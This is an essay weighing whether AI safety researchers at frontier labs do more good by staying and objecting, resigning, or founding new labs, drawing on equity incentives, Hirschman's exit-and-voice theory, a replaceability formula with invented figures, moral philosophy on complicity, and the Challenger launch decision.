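# Whether safety-minded AI researchers do more good by staying and objecting or by leaving

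## The four choices open to a worried researcher

Many people at AI companies believe the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. They disagree about what to do. Some stay and argue for more caution inside the company, some resign without a public explanation, some resign and explain why publicly, and a few have started their own AI companies. Each choice has defenders who think it reduces the danger and critics who think it achieves nothing or makes things worse.

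The dilemma comes from two beliefs that the same person often holds. A researcher might think that her employer's next models may cause a catastrophe, and also that rival companies will build similar models whatever her employer does. The first belief gives her a reason to stop, but the second suggests that stopping would only give the lead to someone less careful.

Neither belief is unusual in the industry. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people within the company share the concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems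 pursue the aims people intend. He puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Nobody has a method for checking such numbers, and they are best read as statements of conviction. But the worry extends beyond these companies. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

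Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described his former colleagues as "locked in a race to get there first". This reasoning can sustain itself, because a company that keeps building for fear of its rivals gives them the same reason to continue.

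### Frontier labs and the two kinds of work in them

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. The word "lab" is a little misleading, since these are large businesses with customers, investors and sales teams.

Most of these labs have linked histories. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, partly as a counterweight to Google. A group of OpenAI staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021; by June 2026, Fortune (2026) put its value at $965 billion. Three younger labs also have founders from OpenAI: Musk started xAI in 2023, the former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and the former chief technology officer Mira Murati launched Thinking Machines in 2025.

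Labs do both capabilities work, which makes models more powerful, and safety work, which makes them less dangerous. Capabilities work includes the search for better algorithms as well as pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Safety staff test models for hazardous abilities, study whether a model's aims match its developers' intentions, protect models from theft, and write rules for when the lab should hold a model back.

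Some work can advance both safety and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. Many researchers regard this as an alignment technique because it helps developers control what a model does. It also made models much more useful, which attracted customers and money and arguably sped up the whole field. Jobs in sales, fundraising or recruitment have a similar effect, since a richer company can train larger models.

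A safety-minded researcher is anyone at a lab who takes catastrophic risk seriously and wants to lower it, whether they work on pretraining, as Coxon did, or on safety, as Hubinger and Marks did. The effect of leaving depends on the job. Losing a pretraining researcher may slow a lab a little, while losing a safety researcher may leave it moving at the same speed with less protection.

### How equity ties staff to the firm

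Labs pay their staff partly in shares or in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. This equity vests, meaning that an employee earns it in instalments by staying. Many technology companies impose a "cliff", a minimum period before the first instalment. Carta's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* describes the one-year cliff as a device that start-ups have used for decades to keep people, with the first 25% of the package vesting at the end of the year. A researcher with a $4 million grant that vests over four years on these terms would forfeit all of it if she left after eleven months, and half of it, or $2 million, if she left after two years.

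Competition for researchers has weakened the vesting cliff, the period new employees must work before receiving their first shares. OpenAI cut this period from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it would end it altogether, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). The company wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares arrived. That rationale concerned risk-taking in general, but it applies to objectors too, because a new employee fired for her criticism before the cliff loses her shares just as she would if she resigned.

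According to Coxon, in September 2026 Anthropic still made employees wait six months for their stock. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left after four months and so gave up his Anthropic stock, but kept his equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

The sums became very large when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) reports about 1.77 billion shares under employee options and 1.03 billion under restricted stock units, which are promises of shares that vest over time. At the offering price of $83 a share, these came to $232.5 billion, or about $43.9 million for each of roughly 5,300 employees. These figures don't subtract what option holders must pay to exercise their options, and individual holdings varied widely. At least 400 early employees stood to hold $100 million or more,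 according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…*.

A worried researcher's unvested shares make leaving expensive. She keeps her vested shares if she leaves, so they give her a reason to want the company to prosper even after she has gone. Coxon drew attention to this incentive when he told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. A public listing may make leaving easier for long-serving staff, who can now sell vested shares and live on the proceeds. On the day trading began, Palazzolo raised the possibility that many would leave, in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* But for a recent hire with most of her grant still unvested, a high share price makes leaving more expensive.

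This wealth gives employees little formal control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of stock for employees that carries votes only on limited matters. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to stockholders, and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Employees therefore cannot outvote the people in charge, and have to persuade them if they want Anthropic to change course.

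### Four strategies and a mixed case

A researcher who stays and objects tries to change the lab from inside. She might write a memo to the executives, argue for a longer period of testing, refuse a project or take a complaint to the board. Her objection lowers the risk if it changes a decision about what the lab trains, tests or releases. She knows about problems before outsiders do, sometimes early enough to prevent them. But she also keeps doing her job, and if that job is capabilities work, her objections have to do more good than her work does harm.

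In a quiet resignation, the researcher leaves without publicly stating her objection. She may tell her manager why she is going, or tell nobody. The lab loses her labour, and she can take her skills elsewhere, for instance to a government institute or a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities. The public learns nothing about the lab from her departure, and her colleagues may learn little.

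In a public resignation, the researcher leaves and openly gives her objection as the reason. Legislators and journalists can see little of what happens in a frontier lab, so it may matter to them that someone with inside knowledge thought the situation bad enough to quit over. Colleagues who stayed may also reconsider. But she gives up her access, and probably most of her influence with the people who run the lab.

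The remaining strategy is to found a splinter lab, a new AI lab whose founders left an existing one or set out to counter one. The founders hope that a more careful company can study the most powerful models directly and show competitors that a lab can be cautious and still compete. The researcher keeps working on frontier AI and adds another competitor to the field, so the good the new lab does must outweigh the harm from any speed it adds to the race.

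People combine these strategies and move between them. A researcher may object for two years, leave quietly and publish her reasons a year later. Her resignation then becomes public, perhaps after the decisions she objected to have taken effect. Moving to an existing competitor counts as a quiet or public resignation, depending on what she says about it, and not as founding a splinter lab.

A researcher can also keep their job and criticise the lab in public, as Hubinger and Marks did in response to Coxon's resignation. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and is not clearly on track to get one. Marks, who stressed that he was not writing on behalf of the company, said that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems and that the most senior employees are the most worried.

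Criticism of this kind reaches the same audience as a public resignation without giving up access, but a sceptic can ask why the speaker still works there. It also depends on what the employer will tolerate, and the two Anthropic cases are a mild test of that. Amodei talks openly about the chance that AI destroys humanity, so employees who say the same are close to the company's own position. Their cases are weaker evidence of what would happen to someone who publicly attacked a particular product launch.

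### Exit, voice and loyalty

The standard vocabulary for such choices comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which studied how firms, organisations and states learn that they are getting worse and what makes them recover. Dissatisfied customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. When people leave, managers can tell that something is wrong, but usually not what. People who complain can give the details, but complaining takes effort, and managers can ignore it. Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that delays exit and so gives voice time to work. It also adds weight to a threat to leave, because managers know that a loyal member would rather stay.

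In Hirschman's terms, objecting from inside is voice, resigning quietly is exit, and resigning publicly is both. Founding a splinter lab is also exit, but Hirschman's unhappy customers switch to an existing competitor, whereas the founder has to create one. Unvested equity delays exit much as loyalty does, but loyalty also gives people a reason to speak up, while a large stake in the company's success may discourage them from doing so.

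Two of Hirschman's arguments bear directly on AI labs. One is that the people who care most about quality can be the first to leave. Hirschman wanted to explain why the Nigerian railways performed badly even though lorries competed with them for freight, which economists would normally expect to force an improvement. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways lost their most forceful critics. The lost revenue didn't push managers to do better because the railways could rely on public money. Hirschman saw the same pattern when a state school declines and the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, leaving behind those least likely to fight for improvement.

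For a lab, the equivalent of quality is care about catastrophic risk. If the most worried researchers leave first, each departure makes the remaining workforce less inclined to object. This effect depends on those researchers having somewhere better to go, so attractive safety jobs outside labs and labs with more careful reputations make it more likely. A lab with ample investment and many applicants may be as little affected by a resignation as the railway was by an empty wagon.

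Hirschman's other argument is that some exits are incomplete. A customer who gives up a bad brand of coffee is rid of the problem, but a parent who moves a child to a private school still lives among people the state school has educated badly. Hirschman observed that where an organisation's output affects everyone in this way, the real choice is between voice from within and voice from outside. AI catastrophe is an extreme instance. A researcher who resigns from a lab still faces the same danger from its models, so leaving lowers that danger only through what it changes at the lab or what she does next. This does not show that she should stay. The same argument can justify staying at any lab, however reckless, so anyone who accepts it needs a separate way to tell when her voice has stopped working.

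*Taking Voice Seriously*, a later article on Hirschman's theory and public services, predicts that leaders respond to discontent when members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, but are less responsive when leaving is possible but difficult. Lab employees with large unvested grants seem to fall into that middle group, since they can leave but would lose a lot of money. The comparison is loose, because the article deals with proposals such as vouchers for public goods rather than with employment. If the comparison holds, making it easier to leave could strengthen the voice of those who stay, because their threat to leave would be more believable, but it could also make the early loss of the best critics more likely.

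### What "more good" means

To ask whether someone does more good by staying or by leaving, one needs a measure. Here a choice does more good if it makes an AI catastrophe less likely than the person's best alternative would have done:

benefit of a choice = P(catastrophe, given her best alternative) − P(catastrophe, given that choice)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe would be 10.00% if a researcher stayed and objected and 9.99% if she resigned in public. Resigning would then do more good, even if the overall risk had risen since the year before. The difference is only a hundredth of a percentage point, but it is a large reduction in expected harm if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Nobody can measure risk this finely or observe what would have happened if the researcher had chosen differently, so people who agree on the facts of a resignation can still disagree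 about whether it helped.

The measure leaves out much that people care about. A researcher may think it wrong to help build a dangerous system even if her refusal changes nothing, just as someone might refuse a job at an arms factory that could easily hire someone else. She may also owe something to her family or colleagues. These reasons are serious, but they are separate from the question of which choice does more good.

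By this measure, the answer also varies from person to person. A pretraining researcher who could move to an institute that tests models faces a different comparison from the head of a safety team whose post the lab might leave empty.

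## How much difference one person's departure makes

The effect of a resignation depends partly on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. If a lab can find an equally good researcher within weeks, losing one barely slows it down, and many lab employees conclude that they might as well keep the job.

Some take the argument further and say that worried researchers ought to stay. The forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges lab employees to quit. The first commenter thinks it more likely than not that AI will kill everyone, but still advises them to stay. The commenter argues that a replacement will probably be almost as good at capabilities work and care far less about the danger. The commenter also thinks it would be better to have worried people at the lab when many employees try to persuade their bosses to pause.

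### The premises of the argument

The case for staying depends on five claims:

1. The lab will fill her job, or hand her work to someone it already employs.
2. Her replacement will do the capabilities part of the job about as well as she does.
3. Her replacement will care less about catastrophic risk and do less to lower it.
4. She has some influence over the lab's decisions that a less worried person would not use.
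5. She could not reduce the risk more by working somewhere else.

People often argue only for the first two claims, which show at most that her departure would not slow the lab. That is no reason for her to stay, because she could still do something more useful with her time.

A simple formula puts the claims together. Let one unit stand for some small, fixed change in the probability of catastrophe. While she stays, her work removes *s* units of risk and adds *a* units, and her objections remove another *v*. If she leaves, she removes *o* units through whatever she does next, including any public warning she gives. There is also a probability *r* that the lab replaces her with someone whose work removes *s′* units and adds *a′*. Subtracting the result of leaving from the result of staying gives:

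value of staying over leaving = (s − a) − r(s′ − a′) + v − o

A positive answer means that she does more good by staying. The three cases below use invented numbers.

| Case | s | a | s′ | a′ | r | v | o | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher with some influence | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 | +1.8 (stay) |
| Same researcher, no influence, better outside job | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 5 | −2.2 (leave) |
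| Capabilities researcher | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 2 | −2.85 (leave) |

In the first case the sum is 1 + 1.8 + 1 − 2. The safety researcher's own work does only slightly more good than harm. The largest positive term, 1.8, comes from keeping out a replacement who would add just as much risk and remove much less. In the second case her work and her likely replacement are the same, but the answer reverses because managers have stopped listening to her and a better job has come up elsewhere.

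For the capabilities researcher, the sum is −4 + 3.15 − 2 = −2.85, so she should leave even though her lab will almost certainly replace her. Even if replacement were certain and she had nothing useful to do outside, staying would score −0.5, because she is a little better than her replacement at work that adds risk.

Being easy to replace favours staying when the replacement would do net harm, and leaving when the replacement would do net good. The safety researcher's score would fall from +1.8 to −0.9 if her successor were as capable and careful as she is, so that s′ were 4. The third claim in the list therefore matters a great deal, although it is a guess about someone she doesn't know.

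The formula also leaves out what the replacement would otherwise have done. If a lab fills a safety post by hiring from a non-profit, the non-profit loses a safety researcher. And the formula treats its terms as independent, although some of them change together. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, observes that criticism carries more weight when it comes from a high performer. A capabilities researcher who wants to raise *v* must therefore do well at the work that raises *a*.

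### Whether labs can replace scarce researchers

80,000 Hours, in a guide last substantially revised in August 2024, gives little weight to the replaceability argument. A job offer is some evidence that a candidate would do the work better than the next person in line, which is worse if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent. A lab short of talent would hire every good candidate it could find, so the person who replaces a departing researcher might well have joined anyway. In that case, the lab ends up one researcher short and *r* is close to zero, even though someone filled the job.

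In the invented cases, if scarcity lowers *r* from 0.9 to 0.2, the capabilities researcher's score drops from −2.85 to −5.3, so she has a much stronger reason to leave. The safety researcher's score drops from +1.8 to +0.4, because she is no longer keeping out a worse replacement.

80,000 Hours also says that replaceability is usually too hard to model to count as an important factor. It is hard to model, since an employee rarely knows whom the lab would hire next or what that person would otherwise do. But leaving *r* out of the sum sets it at zero, which is also a guess. It is safer to try several values and see whether the answer changes. The capabilities researcher's score is negative at every value, from −6 if the lab can't replace her at all to −2.5 if it certainly will. The safety researcher's score runs from 0 to +2.

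A related argument is that one person's work is too small a part of the field to matter. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person adds only about 1/6,000 to the field. The adviser thought the benefit of capabilities work to a safety career could easily outweigh that. 80,000 Hours doesn't reject the argument outright but is wary of it because people can use it to justify unethical acts.

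A pretraining specialist at a frontier lab presumably contributes more than the average conference author, so the fraction probably understates the specialist's share. It may also make the harm look smaller than it is. If the work of 6,000 people raises the probability of human extinction by five percentage points, and they contribute equally, each researcher's share is about 67,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. The five-point figure is invented, but even one a hundred times smaller would leave each researcher with hundreds of expected deaths to weigh against the benefits.

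AI systems that do research also change *r*. If a system could do everything a departing researcher did as well as she did, then *r* would be 1, *s′* would equal *s* and *a′* would equal *a*. Those terms would cancel, leaving v − o, so only her influence and what she could do elsewhere would matter to the comparison. The safety researcher in the first case would score −1 and should leave.

However, AI may not automate capabilities work and safety work at the same time. If AI systems could take over her contribution to capabilities but none of her contribution to safety, her score would rise to +3. Her influence is also hard to predict. A lab that needs fewer people has less reason to fear losing one, but the few who supervise automated research may see dangers that nobody else can. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells lab employees that they have "rare expertise and influence that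 may disappear soon", but doesn't explain why. If that is right, a researcher who saves her influence for later may wait too long.

### Safety work that also speeds up capabilities

Remmelt Ellen disputes the assumption that a safety researcher's *a* is close to zero in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a forum post about jobs at the leading labs. Ellen argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models help engineers turn them into products, and that research on dangerous abilities can give others ideas for building them. Managers under competitive pressure can also move safety staff onto commercial work. And looking serious about safety, which critics call safety-washing, makes it easier for a company to recruit idealistic engineers and lobby politicians.

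80,000 Hours accepts that safety work can speed up AI, and cites reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example. It guesses that much alignment research still lowers risk on balance, but says people disagree sharply about which research does.

Under the formula, this objection matters most when a researcher is hard to replace. If both *a* and *a′* rise from 3 to 5 in the first case, the safety researcher's work does more harm than good, but her score falls only from +1.8 to +1.6 because her replacement would probably do the same harm. If the lab could not replace her at all, she would score −2. The objection is therefore strongest against the scarce specialists whom labs are keenest to hire. It also applies strongly to well-known safety researchers whose names reassure the public, since a lab can fill their posts without replacing their reputations.

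People disagree about how much risk an acceleration adds. According to 80,000 Hours, training larger models on more data with more computing power probably speeds up progress the most. Fine-tuning and building applications matter less, although good products attract money for the next model. 80,000 Hours also raises the possibility of a hardware overhang, in which computing power accumulates while other progress is slow, so that a later burst of progress comes faster and gives society less time to adapt. Slowing down now could then be worse than it looks. Ellen replied that the labs' own purchases lead chipmakers to produce more, so the supply of computing power would not simply keep growing without them. This seems a good reply where the labs are the main buyers, and it weakens the overhang argument but doesn't refute it.

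### Refusing every lab job, or only some

Some people in AI safety tell engineers never to take any job at a frontier lab. In their view, no lab is on course to solve the hard parts of alignment, and most of the safety work that labs support either helps them keep scaling or gives them an excuse to. They think a newcomer's *s* is small and her *a* is large.

They also think that her *v* is close to zero. To change a lab's course, she would need to reach an influential position without coming to share the company's outlook, then push against its commercial interests and withstand the reaction. Many safety-minded people at OpenAI tried something like this and left. They don't expect a newcomer to be much use as a whistleblower either. Labs reserve their most sensitive information for senior staff, and an employee who blows the whistle once will probably lose access afterwards. She may also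 wait for proof that would convince outsiders, and no single event may ever provide it.

The argument about *o* is perhaps the most useful part. Anyone good enough for a lab to hire as a machine learning researcher can probably do good research elsewhere, and policy organisations need people who understand the technology. On this view, those who say "better me than someone else" compare themselves with another applicant but forget to compare the lab job with their other options. Their argument also gives them an odd reason to hope that they aren't too good at their work.

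A reader who cares only about outcomes has reason to take that comparison seriously, but not to accept that the answer is always no. A new recruit's poor prospects do not show that a senior researcher should resign, since the point about access suggests that a long-serving employee has far more influence to lose than a newcomer could hope to gain. A rule that covers every role also treats the engineer who protects a model from theft the same as the one who trains it.

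80,000 Hours gives different advice for different roles. It thinks some of the best jobs for reducing catastrophic risk are in labs, and lists technical safety research, some governance work, the design of safety policies, and information security. Staff in these roles can use stronger models and more computing power than they could outside. For most other jobs, including sales, fundraising and research on more powerful models, it advises people to stay away unless they trust the leadership enough to want the company to succeed. It guesses that protecting powerful systems from theft helps even at an irresponsible company, but that working in communications for one does not.

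80,000 Hours puts little weight on *v*, advising readers not to take a job mainly in the hope of changing the company's culture. It also warns that new colleagues and a high salary may change their minds for bad reasons, and tells them to be ready to quit. Its guide may be biased, because a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president, a connection the guide partly discloses. The division by role is still persuasive, because it follows from how much *s* and *a* differ between jobs. But a job can change after someone accepts it, and 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for jobs aimed at catastrophic risk. An employee therefore has to judge the work she is actually doing.

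### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 even though he believed that the technology it builds has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith wrote that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He had spent nearly seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the effects of advanced AI, and he joined Anthropic to help write the document that sets out how its AI model, Claude, should behave.

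He separates the question of whether Anthropic does more good than harm from the question of whether his working there would. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good, partly because it can study frontier models, share what it learns and support regulation. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, although he notes that one would also have to imagine what its staff would be doing instead. But he says the first question is not "a decisive crux" for him. He knows people at companies he considers more harmful than Anthropic, and thinks some of them are right to be there.

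In a footnote he describes the default, to which such people are exceptions. To a first approximation, a worker should expect to strengthen whatever direction the institution is already taking. If that direction is harmful, so is her work, unless her particular job pushes the other way enough to make up for it. Even a safety researcher therefore starts with some *a*, because she helps the company function.

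Carlsmith also acknowledges weak points in his own *s*. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would do little about that. He still thinks the document matters, partly because a badly written one could cause a disaster even if the system followed it. He is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. On *o*, he says he would most likely leave because he could do better work elsewhere. He also worries that Anthropic already employs too many of the field's safety people, which could encourage groupthink and make them reluctant to criticise the company, and he accepts that he adds to this problem.

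Greg Colbourn commented that Carlsmith's post *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* reads as a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic. A person can consistently think that a company endangers everyone and that their own job there reduces the danger. But that conclusion rests on a small difference between large, uncertain quantities, and the person estimating them has a stake in the result. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post asked why Carlsmith was comfortable taking equity. If his work showed that it was unsafe to train a model further or release it, he could lose a lot of money. Carlsmith had said that he would arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave and to bear a fall in the share price, and he acknowledged that some risk of bias remained.

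His method is the useful part for a reader who cares about outcomes. She should estimate the effect of her own job rather than base her decision on whether the lab is good or bad, and she should ask someone with no money at stake to check her figures.

### When others leave too

The formula describes one person deciding alone. If many researchers leave together, the lab runs short of good replacements and *r* falls for all of them. If *r* falls from 0.9 to 0.4, the hypothetical capabilities researcher's score drops from −2.85 to −4.6, so her departure does more good when others leave too.

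A common reply on AI safety forums is that only researchers worried about AI risk would leave. One commenter guesses that their departure might slow AI progress by 1% while reducing awareness of the risk among AI researchers by 10%, and considers the extra time far too little to justify that loss. These figures aren't based on data, and how much the loss matters depends on what the awareness achieves. If managers ignore their worried staff, losing a tenth of it does little harm, and people who leave can put the same effort into pressing the lab from outside. But the guess fits Hirschman's point about losing the keenest critics first, because a small group of leavers may change the opinions inside a lab more than its speed.

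Moral philosophers have long discussed acts that do harm only when enough people do them. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, explains why such acts are a problem for consequentialism, the view that only an act's results make it right or wrong. If one person's act makes no difference by itself, consequentialism seems unable to condemn it, even when the combined results are bad.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover proposed a partial answer in a 1975 essay, "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". He imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice what any one bandit has taken, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, so each bandit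 has still in effect stolen one lunch.

The speed of AI progress is a matter of degree, so small contributions to it add up. If a hundred researchers each bring a dangerous model forward by one day, the world has over three months less to prepare, and each researcher's day counts. However, Glover's principle does not address the claim that someone else would have done the work. If another researcher would have saved the lab the same day, one researcher's resignation gives the world no more time.

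Glover also describes spirals, in which each act makes the next more likely. People who see others selling a currency lose confidence in it and sell too. A resignation could work the same way if it made lab jobs less respectable, and Ellen hopes for a similar effect if career advisers stop recommending those jobs. Nobody can say in advance how many people it would take to start a spiral, and most departures probably don't start one.

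### Doing good and refusing to take part

The formula leaves out complicity, which is the responsibility a person shares for a harm by taking part in it. 80,000 Hours appeals to this idea when it says there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work, even if someone else would do it anyway.

The standard example is George, a chemist whom the philosopher Bernard Williams invented in *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart. In *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridged version for students, George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and the strain on his wife and small children is doing harm. An older colleague offers him a job in a laboratory that studies chemical warfare. George objects to chemical warfare, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will certainly go to someone without such scruples, who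 will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

In the formula's terms, *r* is 1 and *a′* is larger than *a*. If George would add 2 units of risk and his rival 4, and George has nothing useful to do elsewhere, he scores +2 and should take the job. Williams accepts that this is the utilitarian answer but thinks it is wrong, because George's opposition to such weapons is one of the commitments central to who he is. Williams writes that demanding he drop it whenever other people's plans change the calculation is "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". On this view, people have a special responsibility for their own actions, beyond their responsibility for what others do.

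Williams accepts that refusing may sometimes be wrong. In his other example, a captain is about to have twenty captives shot, but offers to free nineteen of them if a visitor named Jim kills one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should accept. AI research resembles Jim's case in the number of lives at stake, but no one can tell the researcher exactly what will happen if she refuses.

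A reader who cares only about outcomes won't accept integrity as a reason in itself, but she can still learn from how the examples work. The answer in George's case depends on his colleague's certainty about the next applicant, and few researchers can be that certain about who would replace them. Williams also warns that people invoke vague and distant effects to reach the respectable answer. A researcher who wants to resign and justifies it by an effect on public opinion that she can't describe should ask whether she would accept equally weak evidence for staying.

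Glover accepts that consequences should decide such cases, but thinks that people who say "someone else will do it" usually overlook some of them. A scientist who refuses the weapons job can look for research that is useful to society. If she takes it, the applicant she displaces might not do the same, since other applicants may not care whether their research is useful. Refusing on principle could also make weapons research slightly less respectable among her colleagues, and it leaves her free to campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If she takes the job intending to work slowly, the pretence may make her less honest in the rest of her life.

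These effects belong in *a* and *o*, and they usually count against taking the job, though Glover doesn't claim that they always outweigh the reasons for taking it. A scientist with little standing, a large family and no prospect of other useful work might do better to accept. He remarks that a refusal by someone with the standing of the philosopher Bertrand Russell could have a large effect, while most people attract little notice.

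Glover is more critical of what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie may come into the world, even rule it, but not with his help. Someone who follows this principle when the consequences clearly favour taking part avoids complicity, but other people are probably worse off as a result. Glover thinks we find the principle attractive partly because we confuse judging acts with judging people. We can admire the honesty and courage of someone who refuses and still think she made the wrong choice.

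Pomona College's course notes *Making No Difference* (2021) describe the danger that people taught to reason this way could use bad arguments about making no difference to excuse terrible behaviour. A lab employee has a particular reason to be careful, because the claim that someone else would do her job if she left also justifies keeping her salary and unvested shares. She should want better evidence for that claim than for a conclusion that would cost her money.

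## Objecting from inside: how it works and why it fails

In the formula for one researcher's choice, *v* stood for the risk that her objections remove. 80,000 Hours tells readers not to count on this reduction, and some critics of the labs think it is near zero. Whether they are right depends on what happens between her objection and the lab's decision.

### How an objection changes a decision

Suppose a lab plans to release a model on Friday. On Tuesday a researcher finds that it helps users with a dangerous task more readily than the previous model did. She can object in time only because she has seen test results that no outsider has. Many of her colleagues won't have seen them either, since any fast-moving company with more than a thousand staff shares information poorly. Her first job is to get the results to someone who can delay the release.

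How much an objecting researcher can do depends on the lab's procedures. If a release needs the head of safety's signature, a refusal stops it until somebody more senior intervenes. Without that requirement, the executives can hear the researcher out and release the model anyway. The procedures also determine who has the burden of proof. A serious doubt is enough to delay a release that requires a positive finding that the model is safe, but if the release goes ahead by default, the researcher has to show that harm will follow, which is much harder.

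Allies help because an executive can dismiss one worried researcher as anxious more easily than the engineers who have to run the release. Allies also repeat the objection in meetings the researcher doesn't attend. It helps even more to offer another way to reach the same goal. The executives want revenue, or want to beat a rival, and they would have to give that up if they cancelled the release. If they add a filter that takes two days to build, or release to a few customers first, they still get most of what they want.

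The possibility that a researcher will leave gives her leverage if the executives believe she would go and would be sorry to lose her. She rarely needs to mention it.

### The Challenger launch

The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 shows that an objection can have nearly all of these advantages and still fail. NASA bought the shuttle's booster rockets from Morton Thiokol. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the rockets' segments. On the afternoon before the launch, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at the Florida launch site would fall far below freezing overnight. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rings and let burning gas escape.

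The engineers had test data, photographs of soot from earlier flights and the support of their vice president for engineering, Robert Lund. In a conference call that evening, Lund advised NASA not to launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. At that point the objection had worked, and Thiokol could in effect veto the launch.

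Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes in private and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through the sketches and photographs again, and stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and the three other managers reversed the recommendation, and one of them, Joe Kilminster, sent NASA a signed approval. Challenger broke apart just over a minute after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard.

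Lund later testified that NASA normally made Thiokol prove that its rocket was ready, but that night he felt he had to prove that it wasn't. The engineers could show that the risk had risen, but not that the rings would fail. They also had to explain why gas had leaked past a ring on a flight at 75°F, although the damage at 53°F was much worse. Thiokol's $800 million contract was also up for renewal that year and carried a $10 million penalty if the boosters delayed a launch, according to The Public's Radio. The commission concluded that the managers had changed their minds to accommodate a major customer.

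The officials in charge of the launch never learned of the dispute. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Brian Russell, a Thiokol engineer who was in the room, still regrets that he didn't say there was a dissenting view, but Boisjoly maintained that the engineers had already reached people with the power to stop the launch and could have done nothing more. Several NASA officials testified that they would have objected if they had known how strongly the engineers opposed the launch. Though easy to say after a disaster, this is at least plausible, because Hardy had been willing to defer to Thiokol an hour earlier.

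Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval, according to Michigan Public's *Remembering Allan McDonald* (2021). His refusal made no difference because Kilminster could sign instead. A refusal to sign is a veto only if nobody else can sign. The company held the veto that night, and its managers could use it or give it up. An AI lab's safety team is in the same position if executives can set aside its findings without telling the board.

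McDonald had more effect afterwards. He stood up in a closed hearing and told the commission about the original recommendation, which a NASA official had glossed over. Thiokol demoted him. A congressman then introduced a resolution threatening to bar the company from NASA contracts, and Thiokol made him a vice president and put him in charge of redesigning the joints. He knew no more than he had on the night of the launch, but Congress had given him leverage. NASA also changed its procedures so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. Seventeen years later it lost another shuttle, Columbia, and the investigation again blamed barriers that stifled professional disagreement.

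### Ten people in a careless lab

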